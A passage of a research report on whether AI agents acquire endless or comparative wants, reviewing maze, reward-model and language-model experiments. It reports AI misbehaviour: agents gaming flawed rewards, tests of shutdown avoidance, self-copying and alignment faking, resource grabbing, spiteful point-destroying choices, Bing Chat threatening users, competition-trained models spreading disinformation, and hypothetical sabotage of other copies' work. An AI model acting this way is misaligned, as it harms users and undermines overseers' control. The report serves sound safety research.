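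If agents collect too much because they have never had a surplus, giving them one in training should help. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the keys-and-chests game to find out how much surplus they need. Their ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their surplus mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of maze, though chests are harder to find when there are only three.

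They varied the share of training mazes with surplus keys from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With standard training, agents kept putting keys first until these mazes made up around 10% of the total. In other games, a smaller share of corrective levels was enough. It took about 1% in a game where a mouse had to learn to look for cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on. Langosco and colleagues had largely corrected the coin agents' behavior by moving the coin in 2% of levels.

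A rare surplus has little effect on training because it barely changes an agent's average score. Suppose the best possible score in every maze is 1, and an agent that pursues keys for their own sake scores 1 in ordinary mazes and 0 in those with a surplus. If 1% of mazes have a surplus, its average score is 0.99, so training that accepts any score within 0.01 of the best may accept this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that a wrong goal can survive training, though not that it will, whenever the share of situations that expose it is no larger than the shortfall in score that training tolerates.

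The proposed remedy is to choose training mazes by regret, the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's own score. The agent that pursues keys for their own sake has a regret of 0 in ordinary mazes and 1 in surplus ones. A program that selects high-regret mazes will therefore keep training it on surplus mazes until its behaviour changes. In theory, an ideal version of this method prevents the problem whatever mix of mazes the agent meets later.

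The results depended on how well the program could measure regret. The strongest version calculated the exact best possible score for each maze, and it prevented most of the trouble at every nonzero share of surplus mazes the researchers tried. A more realistic version used the highest score reached so far in training on that maze. If an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, this version estimates zero regret when the agent opens one again, and it drops the maze. In the keys-and-chests game, one method that relied on this estimate did worse than standard training.

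These results support the earlier suggestion that a lasting want for means depends heavily on whether the agent has practised having enough. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can create the revealing situations and reward the agent correctly in them. That is easy with keys and probably with simulated money, but much harder with influence over people, because a training exercise that gave an agent more real influence than it needed would already be dangerous.

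### When a reward model mistakes a means for an end

In the maze experiments, the reward was correct but the agents learned something else from it. Marklund and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the agent does exactly what its reward favours but the reward is slightly wrong.

Their example has three states, which we can picture as waiting for a ticket, holding a ticket and seeing a show. The agent gets a reward of 0 for each step it waits, −1 for each step it holds the ticket, and M for seeing the show, which we can set at 100. When a waiting agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a probability e of 0.01 at each step, so it waits 100 steps on average. Once it has the ticket, it can go to the show or stay where it is. After the show, it goes back to waiting.

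The intended plan is to go to the show every time. An average round takes 102 steps (100 waiting, one with the ticket and one at the show) and earns 0 − 1 + 100 = 99, or about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the designers mistakenly give the agent 5 instead of −1 for each step it holds the ticket. A full round then appears to earn 105 over 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while keeping the ticket forever appears to earn 5 per step. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore never see the show. It earns −1 per step by the true reward, which is the worst result possible.

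| Plan | Reward per step as the designers wrote it | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the show every time | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Keep the ticket | 5 | −1 |
| Keep waiting | 0 | 0 |

A much smaller mistake would have had the same effect. If the ticket brings x per step, keeping it beats a full round when x is greater than (x + 100)/102, or x is above 0.99. So the agent will hoard its ticket if the designers make each step of holding it worth 1% of the reward for the show.

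Designers who learn a reward from people's choices could easily make this mistake. On the intended plan, someone who starts with a ticket can expect about 97 more total reward than someone who starts out waiting, and someone who starts at the show can expect about 99 more. The ticket is worth nearly as much as the show, although holding it is unpleasant. People will choose a ticket over a longer wait, and, as with Alice's vegetables, common reward-learning methods can wrongly count that choice as evidence that people enjoy holding the ticket.

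Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and choose by long-run value, a standard reward-learning method learns each state's value instead of its reward. If people compare longer sequences, the method learns a blend of the two. With the numbers above, the agent starts keeping its ticket when value makes up slightly more than 2% of the blend.

The example is so sensitive because the agent can't return to the end often but can stay with the means indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Therapists begin by asking a patient to resist the urge for a minute or so. If the reward model has learned to reward these short successes, the AI may get more reward by repeating them than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave. Money could have the same two features for an agent whose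 reward depended on its balance, since the balance remains at every step until the agent spends it.

Something similar happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and finishing the level would have ended the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

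This is the clearest case of a means becoming an end, because the means is now part of the reward. On Rigoli's account, people would have to make the same change to come to value money for its own sake. But neither the ticket-holder nor the climber accumulates anything. The first needs only one ticket, and the second looks more contented than greedy. For an agent to always want more, the mistaken reward would have to grow with the amount the agent holds.

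Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that designers can reward progress without creating this trap by giving each state a score, Φ, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. If we give the ticket a score of 5 and ignore discounting, the agent gains 5 when it gets the ticket and loses 5 when it uses it. Keeping the ticket brings no extra reward, so it still earns −1 per step. A full round still earns 99, so the intended plan remains the best one. This helps designers who write the rewards themselves, but a reward model learned from people's choices won't have this form unless someone finds a way to separate what people enjoy from what they expect.

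### A key that opens nothing

Language models may start with associations that a maze agent would have to learn from scratch. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in small grid worlds. When the agent needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. In another version, the grid contained a key that opened nothing but still systematically affected the agent's behaviour.

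The researchers suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association. Since the useless key wasn't part of the task, following instructions can't fully explain its effect. But the model could also have mistaken the key for something useful, as the children may have done with the plastic discs. We would learn more by telling the agent that the key opens nothing, and by putting twenty keys in the grid to see whether it collects them all.

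### What reinforcement does to a language model's answers

Other researchers have asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to behave as instrumental convergence predicts. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios for this purpose. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used it to test copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at 16 points in its later training.

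In that training, the model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental behaviour, and the researchers counted the answers that scored 0.5 or more. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same answers as a check.

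| Stage of training | Answers counted, out of 76 | Rate | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. Between then and the peak at step 200, only six more answers met the criterion, and the rates at the saved points on either side of the peak were 34.2% and 38.2%, so the peak could be partly chance. The later decline is larger and steadier. The rate for a bigger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end, although the researchers didn't test it in between.

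The two judges agreed least at the peak, on 55.3% of answers. They would have agreed on 50% if each had flagged half of the answers at random, so we can infer little from this agreement about which answers showed the behaviour. They agreed much more about the final model.

The length limit may also have affected the results. The researchers cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words, and the model reasons in writing before it answers. If the later versions reasoned for longer, some of their answers may have stopped before they reached a plan that a judge could object to.

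More important for the question of insatiable wants, none of the six scenario categories measures whether a model gathers more money or computing power than it needs. They cover avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. Some of the prompts also invite the behaviour they test for. One tells the model to make a climate conference a success, mentions sceptics who might disrupt it, and asks for any steps "that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that responds with a secret plan may only be doing what it was asked.

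The result counts against a simple prediction that more reinforcement always means more power-seeking. But Alparslan and colleagues note that tasks in mathematics and coding give little direct incentive to acquire resources. Training on a long project with its own budget would be a better test, and the rate might move the other way.

### Tasks that make resources useful

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) comes closer to measuring acquisition, because it counts resource-gathering as well as resistance to shutdown, and it records what agents do rather than what they write about imaginary situations. The agents work at a computer terminal with realistic files, including logs, company policies and instructions for routine jobs, and the tasks do little to encourage misbehaviour. The benchmark samples each model 168 times, which is enough to detect a common tendency but not a rare one. A model that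 never misbehaved in those samples could still do so about 2% of the time.

Even a clear result on such a test would leave two explanations open. An agent that gives itself extra computing power may be doing so as part of a plan to finish the job, or out of a habit of taking whatever is available. To tell which, a researcher could let the agent finish the job and then leave more computing power within reach. An agent that took power only to finish the job would have no further use for it, so taking more would suggest a habit.

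Tests in which agents run a business have the opposite problem, because they make earning money the task. In Vending-Bench, a language model manages a simulated vending-machine business, and its score is the money it makes. A model that never stops trying to earn more is doing what the test rewards, so we can't infer that it wants money for its own sake. The simulation would reveal more if the owner told the agent halfway through that the business had earned enough and that it should now keep customers happy. An agent following instructions would change its prices and stock, while one that kept raising margins would be showing either a habit or a want. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving the agent an unfamiliar way to make money that harmed something it had been told to protect.

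A task that penalizes both too much and too little would also reveal a habit of getting more. Suppose an agent has to keep a tank at 50 litres and loses a point for every litre above or below. If it keeps pumping after the tank reaches 50, it loses points at once, whereas in a business simulation the same habit would raise its score. Metoyer cites Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö, who have proposed small grid-world tests built around needs and other goals with limits. An agent that does well on these tests has learned to stop at a target it can observe. It might still keep gathering when nobody has set a target, as is usually the case with money.

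### Capping what satisfaction can earn

Designers could also try to build the limit into the reward. The homeostatic reward described at the start of the report has such a limit, and Metoyer tested whether that limit is enough to keep an agent at its task.

The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which earned them a reward of up to 1. They could also earn up to 0.75 by relieving their three needs. Metoyer gave some of them an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Solving the task was still the best plan. On 200 sample layouts, an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and then going to the goal, but never more than 0.75 if it failed the task.

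Most agents with the reset action still failed, solving the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task with a different layout, agents succeeded in none of 20 runs with the reset action and in all 20 without it.

The agents' behaviour was closer to aimless than compulsive, and their choices were almost as varied as random ones. When needs grew slowly, they pressed the reset button on only 6 to 10% of steps, whereas an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14%. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in about one in six. They still collected well over 90% of the satisfaction available to them.

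Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent acting at random in a 640-step episode resets its needs about 91 times, which keeps them low without any effort. It therefore has little more satisfaction to gain by improving, and the frequent small rewards from relieving its needs may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. On this account the agents never learned to want the goal, whereas a miser learns what money can buy before he stops spending it.

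The satisfaction signal was helpful when the agents couldn't tamper with it. In one comparison, agents with only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the homeostatic reward raised this to 20, and adding the reset action as well lowered it to 1. Charging the agents for each reset restored their performance:

| Charge for each reset | Runs that solved the task, out of 20 |
|---|---|
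| None | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |

The cap still had some effect. When Metoyer gave other agents a fixed, uncapped bonus every time they picked up the key or used the door, all 20 runs exploited it, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. Under the same training settings, no run with the capped reward and no reset action did this. But when Metoyer turned on a common adjustment that rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience, 9 of 20 runs with the capped reward and needs growing at a moderate rate kept dropping the key and picking it up again.

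In the second task, agents gave up this habit on their own. Early in training, those whose needs grew fastest typically peaked at about 28 pick-ups per episode. By the end, they picked up the key only once or twice and then solved the task. They were still learning, and finishing the task earned more reward. The agents in the keys-and-chests experiment could not correct themselves this way, because they were no longer learning when the researchers tested them.

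The homeostatic reward subtracts what it earlier added, much like the scoring rule that Andrew Ng and colleagues proposed. Both are designed to give an agent no reason to prefer the means to the end. Metoyer's agents show that this design isn't sufficient, because learning can settle on a plan far from the best one. A designer who wanted agents to stop once they had enough would also have to check that they couldn't reach that level too easily by other routes.

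### AIs that avoid gambles

William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed limiting how AIs value resources. An AI that was risk-averse about resources would prefer a modest but reliable gain to a gamble for enormous power. Such an AI might cooperate with people in return for a small reward, even if its goals differed from theirs.

Suppose an AI values x units of resources at x/(x + 1). Ten units are worth 0.91 to it, and a million are worth almost 1. People offer it ten units for cooperating. It could instead try to seize a million, but would end up with nothing if it failed. An AI that valued every unit equally would make the attempt if its chance of success were above 1 in 100,000. The risk-averse AI would do so only if its chance were above about 91%.

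As with the logarithmic curve described earlier, this AI's want is still unbounded. It would take another thousand units if it could get them without risk or effort. A sufficiently capable AI might also be more than 91% sure of success, and then its caution wouldn't protect anyone.

The offer also has to be credible. If the AI thought there was a 20% chance that people would break their promise and give it nothing, cooperation would be worth only 0.8 × 0.91, or 0.73, and a 73% chance of success would be enough to tempt it. Risk aversion could even give it a reason to gather resources, since a reserve would protect it if it lost what it had been promised.

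Developers would also have to train this attitude into the AI, and the spare keys show how that could go wrong. Developers can reward an AI for choosing safe options in thousands of small gambles. But an AI that had learned to value resources as intended might make the same choices in those gambles as one that had only learned to pick guaranteed options. The second AI might choose very differently from the first when no option was guaranteed, and developers cannot include a real opportunity to seize power in its training.

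## Whether comparative wants could reach AI by other routes

An AI might acquire comparative wants without an evolutionary history. Under the argument from human insatiability, only the learned kind of endless want should reappear in AI, because comparative wants need such a history. But an AI could also acquire them by imitating people who compare themselves with others, learning from people's approval, or competing with other AIs. Many training methods also score each answer against an average, which looks like a comparison.

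An agent can try to beat others without caring about rank, because some contests reward only the winner. The clearest sign of a comparative want would be if an agent gave up something useful to get ahead of another agent, even though being ahead brought it no other benefit.

### Imitating people who compare themselves

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and people write a great deal about envy, pride and rivalry. Heylighen, who thinks AI has no drive of its own, accepts that language models absorb human values from this text. He expects these values to appear when a prompt makes them relevant, but he doesn't think they persist outside that context as a biological drive does.

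The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* suggests how such a trait could become more lasting. The Center thinks that models contain latent personas, or bundles of traits that tend to go together in human writing. Training that strengthens one trait can bring out others in the same bundle. For example, if ambitious characters in fiction are often envious, training a model to be ambitious might make it envious too. The Center also points to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which briefly threatened its users and acted jealous of their wives.

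In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) looked for envy in eight language models. In one test, a model chose among four options that gave points to itself and to another model. The researchers then told it that it was ahead or behind, by a small or large margin, and let it change its choice. Finally, they told it the other model's choice, which they had made up, and let it change its own again.

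They used three versions of the game. Each cell below shows the chooser's points, the other model's points, and the chooser's lead in brackets.

| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 9 (−4) |
| B | 4, 2 (+2) | 4, 1 (+3) | 4, 1 (+3) |
| C | 1, −1 (+2) | 2, −2 (+4) | 1, −2 (+3) |
| D | −3, −5 (+2) | −1, −6 (+5) | −3, −4 (+1) |

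Option A always gives both models the most points. Yet in the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B on every turn. Choosing B gave them one point less than A and the other model five points less, but it put them two points ahead instead of two behind. Generosity can't explain this choice, and neither can a simple dislike of inequality, since the gap is two points either way.

Some models were more destructive. After an aggressive move by its supposed opponent, Qwen3-30B switched from A to C, giving up four points. B would have given it the same lead as C and three more points, so the switch made sense only as a way to hurt its opponent. Llama 4 Maverick also lost points by harming the other model, while Grok-3-mini mostly pursued its own points.

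The prompts could explain much of this. They described the game as a 100-point evaluation and told each model whether it was leading or lagging. Claude defended its choice of B partly by saying that a modest lead was reasonable in a competitive evaluation. A model that tries to win what looks like a contest may just be following instructions. The researchers could test this by telling the models that nobody would compare their scores.

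Mistakes could explain some of the other choices. DeepSeek picked an option that gave it −3 points and the other model −4, and wrongly described the result as a one-point difference in the other model's favour. The researchers also label the models inconsistently. They call Mistral Small cooperative for reliably choosing B and justifying it as fair, but they suspect Claude and DeepSeek of hiding competitiveness behind ethical language when those models make the same choice.

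Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models envy questionnaires written for people. One item was about how hard it is to accept that GPT-5-mini is the smarter model. On a scale from 1 to 7, average ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73. The ratings don't match how the models played the game. Grok-3-mini gave some of the most envious answers, although it mostly pursued its own points, while Llama 4 Maverick, which played destructively, gave moderate ones. These models may have been writing what an envious character would say.

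Questionnaires and simple choice tests can also mislead in this way more generally. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' choices on 15 standard tests of preferences with their behaviour in three games about shared resources. The tests didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games, but behaviour in one game helped predict behaviour in another. The models' priorities also broadly followed the personas the researchers assigned them, which suggests that a prompt can give a model a comparative want as part of a role.

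### Other tests of envy in language models

Economists often describe attitudes to inequality with two numbers. In a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a person loses α units of satisfaction for each unit they are behind someone else and β units for each unit they are ahead. People usually have a higher α than β, so they mind being behind more than being ahead.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated that Google's Gemma has an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542, the reverse of the human pattern. The α estimate is doubtful, because a model with that α should refuse any offer below about 24% of the money, and Gemma accepted every positive offer. If Gemma really accepts any positive offer, it is even less envious than estimated.

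Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, also found little sign that models want to be ahead of others. They asked openly available models to divide a sum between themselves and someone else, and most offered close to half. The models' estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than is typical in people. But the models kept more for themselves when the researchers presented the same decision as a currency exchange.

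In the first version of the points game, A is worth 5 − 2α and B is worth 4 − 2β, so a model should choose B only if α exceeds β by more than 0.5. Gemma's estimated β is higher than its α, so it should choose A. The studies tested different models, but the difference in setting may matter more. A request to share money resembles texts about fairness, while news that a rival is ahead resembles texts about contests.

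Some models will also pay to punish unfairness. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), GPT models punished very unfair splits even more often than people did, but didn't punish fair ones. DeepSeek-V3 often punished unfair splits, almost regardless of what it had to pay. This looks more like enforcing a rule than acting on envy, though an envious player with the smaller share might also punish unfair splits.

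The largest of these studies, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found almost no competitiveness or dislike of inequality in the written reasoning of six models playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, recorded more than 50,000 decisions, and had another model check the reasoning for 15 possible motives.

Written reasoning may leave out a model's real motives, but the models' choices support the same conclusion. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A player who cared only about being ahead would have no reason to prefer 2 each to 1 each. When the models could agree on binding contracts, they achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation across the games. If they had any desire to be ahead, it was too weak to override a plain instruction to earn points.

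### Learning from approval

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of their answers. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. It gives each answer a score, r, and a common formula turns the scores into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 88%. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This resembles Byrnes's proposal that people have an inborn reward for approval, which he thinks leads them to seek prestige.

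The training does seem to make models give answers that people will like. Cook and colleagues describe research by Sharma and others in which five leading assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear, even when it was wrong. Human raters sometimes preferred these agreeable answers to correct ones, so training on their ratings would reinforce such answers. Cook and colleagues also describe a study in which GPT-4 gave more extroverted and emotionally stable answers to a personality test when the context suggested that someone might be judging it.

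Pleasing people is different from seeking status. A person who seeks status wants a lasting reputation, takes credit for successes and may resent praise for a rival. Raters usually judge one answer at a time, and the model doesn't carry its reputation into the next question. It can't earn a higher score by claiming credit for past work or by making another assistant look bad. Training on these ratings seems more likely to produce the submissive AI that Heylighen expects than one that seeks status.

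An assistant could learn to seek status if it worked with the same people for months and its reward depended on how much they trusted it. A good reputation would lead to higher scores later, so training could strengthen attempts to win credit and avoid blame. If users also had to choose which of several assistants to keep, making the others look worse might increase an assistant's reward. To test whether such an assistant cared about status for its own sake, researchers could give it a chance to claim credit for a colleague's work when nobody would use the information about who did it.

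A limited amount of approval might also be enough to satisfy an AI that wants it. *The Case for Satiating Cheaply Satisfied AI Preferences* argues that some unintended motives, such as a desire for high reward, may take few resources to satisfy. It recommends that developers consider satisfying them as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. Developers could give a perfect score to an AI that only wanted one, but they couldn't satisfy ten AIs that each wanted to score higher than the other nine.

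### Competing with other models

Of the four routes, competition is most like evolution, because it can reward one agent for another's failure. Developers already use it to train language models. *SPADE* (2026) describes several self-play methods, including one in which models compete in a word game. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models played two-player language games against copies of themselves, and the reasoning skills they gained carried over to other tasks.

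These games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If the first player's reward is r, the second player's is −r, and the first player's lead is r − (−r), or 2r. Whatever maximises a player's reward therefore also maximises its lead. Such training rewards the same play whether an agent wants points, wants to beat its opponent or wants to make it suffer. The difference would appear only in a game where both players could gain.

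In *MARSHAL* (2025), agents trained only on competitive games did worse in a system where models had to cooperate than agents trained on both competitive and cooperative games. But the agents trained only on competitive games may have lacked practice at working together, so this doesn't show that they wanted to beat their partners.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, examine how competition could produce something worse than a wish to be ahead. They define spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. They describe four ways in which training might favour it:

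- A spiteful agent may get its way because others believe it would accept heavy losses to hurt them.
- Harming others may be a direct way to score well, as in a contest that only the top scorer wins.
- An AI may copy spite from people, or infer it from their choices.
- A milder tendency, such as punishing cheats, may spread to situations where it serves no purpose.

The second way depends on how developers choose between agents. Suppose two agents have 10 points each and one is about to reach 13. The other can either earn 2 more points or give up 1 point to destroy 5 of its rival's. Earning points would leave it behind, 12 to 13, while sabotage would put it ahead, 9 to 8. Sabotage therefore gets the agent kept if developers keep only the top scorer, but not if they keep any agent with at least 12 points.

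Macé and colleagues therefore recommend selecting agents on absolute performance when they interact. The choice matters less when model variants take separate tests, because none of them can lower another's score. Sabotage also helps less when an agent has many rivals, because harming one of a hundred will seldom put it first.

In the fourth way, agents might learn to cooperate because each threatens to punish any betrayal forever. If no agent betrays another during training, the threat is never carried out, so training never corrects it for being too harsh. The agents could then punish far too harshly when a betrayal finally happened. Macé and colleagues name an excessive concern for honour or status as another trait that could make conflict more likely, but they don't work out how it would arise.

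*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what models learn from competing for an audience. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message the majority chose.

Some of the trained models became more persuasive and less honest, even though the prompts told them to stay truthful. With one method, the trained Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Real people also preferred the other model's sales pitches after training, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases.

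Competition may not have caused all of the dishonesty. Another method increased misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches from 0.91% to 1.43% but raised their success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Llama's social media posts became more persuasive after training, while their rate of disinformation fell.

The experiment shows even less about comparative wants, because both messages came from the same model. It had no other seller to envy or harm, and the training rewarded it only for persuading an audience. A model that wanted only to be persuasive would have learned the same things. The study does show that training a model to win over an audience can lead it to mislead people, which is dangerous whether or not the model wants to outdo others.

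Selection can also favour cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more points became more common. In the ordinary games, selection drove out the more cooperative models. When the models could play repeatedly, sign contracts or let a mediator act for them, selection raised cooperation to 90–100%. The simulation shows that competition favours hostile behaviour only under some rules, but it doesn't show what further training would do, because it changed only how common each model was.

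### Scoring each answer against an average

Some common training methods have a comparison built into them. In group-relative methods, a model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Suppose four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average is 5, so the training signals are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The program makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely.

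| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Fourth answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Training signal | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Score with 10 added | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| Training signal | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the signal, just as making everyone richer doesn't make people happier if they compare themselves with their neighbours.

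But the program uses the signal to change the model, and the model doesn't have to end up pursuing that signal. The model writes each answer separately and can't see or affect the others, so it can beat the average only by writing an answer with a higher absolute score. A model that cared only about quality would therefore write the same things as one that cared only about beating its other answers, and training wouldn't favor the competitive one.

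Subtracting the average also doesn't change which answer is best. It mainly makes learning steadier, as the critic's estimate does in the actor-critic methods described earlier. If the model improves until every answer scores 8, all the signals are zero. A person might become restless at that point, but the model stops changing and keeps writing answers that score 8.

This would change if the answers could affect each other. Suppose four copies of a model share a folder, and the copy that scored 6 deletes the work of the copy that scored 8. That work now scores 0, so the average falls from 5 to 3. The saboteur still scores 6, but its signal rises from 1 to 3. Training would strengthen sabotage even though the group did worse. As in the contest between two agents, the danger comes from combining relative scores with the power to harm others.

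### Goals that depend on expectations

A designer could also put the comparison into what the agent pursues, as Dubey and colleagues did by giving simulated agents a target. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, goes further and proposes an agent that chooses its own goals by comparing what it could achieve with what it expects. The appeal of a goal g in situation s is:

U = V(s) − V̂(s)

V is the discounted reward the agent can actually expect if it pursues the goal, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. V̂ is the agent's current estimate of V. The difference equals the sum of the discounted surprises, good and bad, that the agent will meet on the way, as long as its estimates stay fixed while it adds them up.

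Once the agent has chosen a goal, V̂ is a fixed number, so subtracting it doesn't change the best plan, just as with the four answers. But each goal has its own V̂, so the comparison can change which goal the agent chooses.

Suppose an agent has mastered a maze worth 0.9 and estimates its value correctly. It has also found a new maze worth 0.6, which it values at only 0.2. A maze's appeal is the gap between its real value and the agent's estimate, so the familiar maze has an appeal of 0 and the new one has an appeal of 0.4. The agent therefore chooses the new maze. As it learns the way, its estimate rises to 0.6 and the appeal falls to 0. An agent that maximised value would have stayed with the first maze.

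This would be a comparative want without any evolutionary history. Its reference point is the agent's own expectations, so it resembles a receding want and doesn't require other agents to exist. Gershman supports the idea with evidence that people often prefer a rising series of payments even when the total is lower. In one gambling task, people's moment-to-moment happiness also closely followed how recent results compared with their expectations.

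Gershman also considers a mixture of ordinary value and surprise, V − (1 − a)V̂, where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on ordinary value. If a is 0.5, the familiar maze has an appeal of 0.45 and the new one 0.5, so the agent still tries the new maze first. Once the agent has learned the new maze, that maze's appeal drops to 0.3 and the agent returns to the old one. An agent that puts enough weight on ordinary value can therefore settle on a familiar, good option once the alternatives are no longer surprising.

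Even an agent that cared only about surprise would not necessarily want more and more money. It would look for goals it didn't yet know how to reach, and would lose interest in making another million once it could predict exactly how to do it. It would keep accumulating money only if each larger fortune was harder to reach than the last but easier than it had expected.
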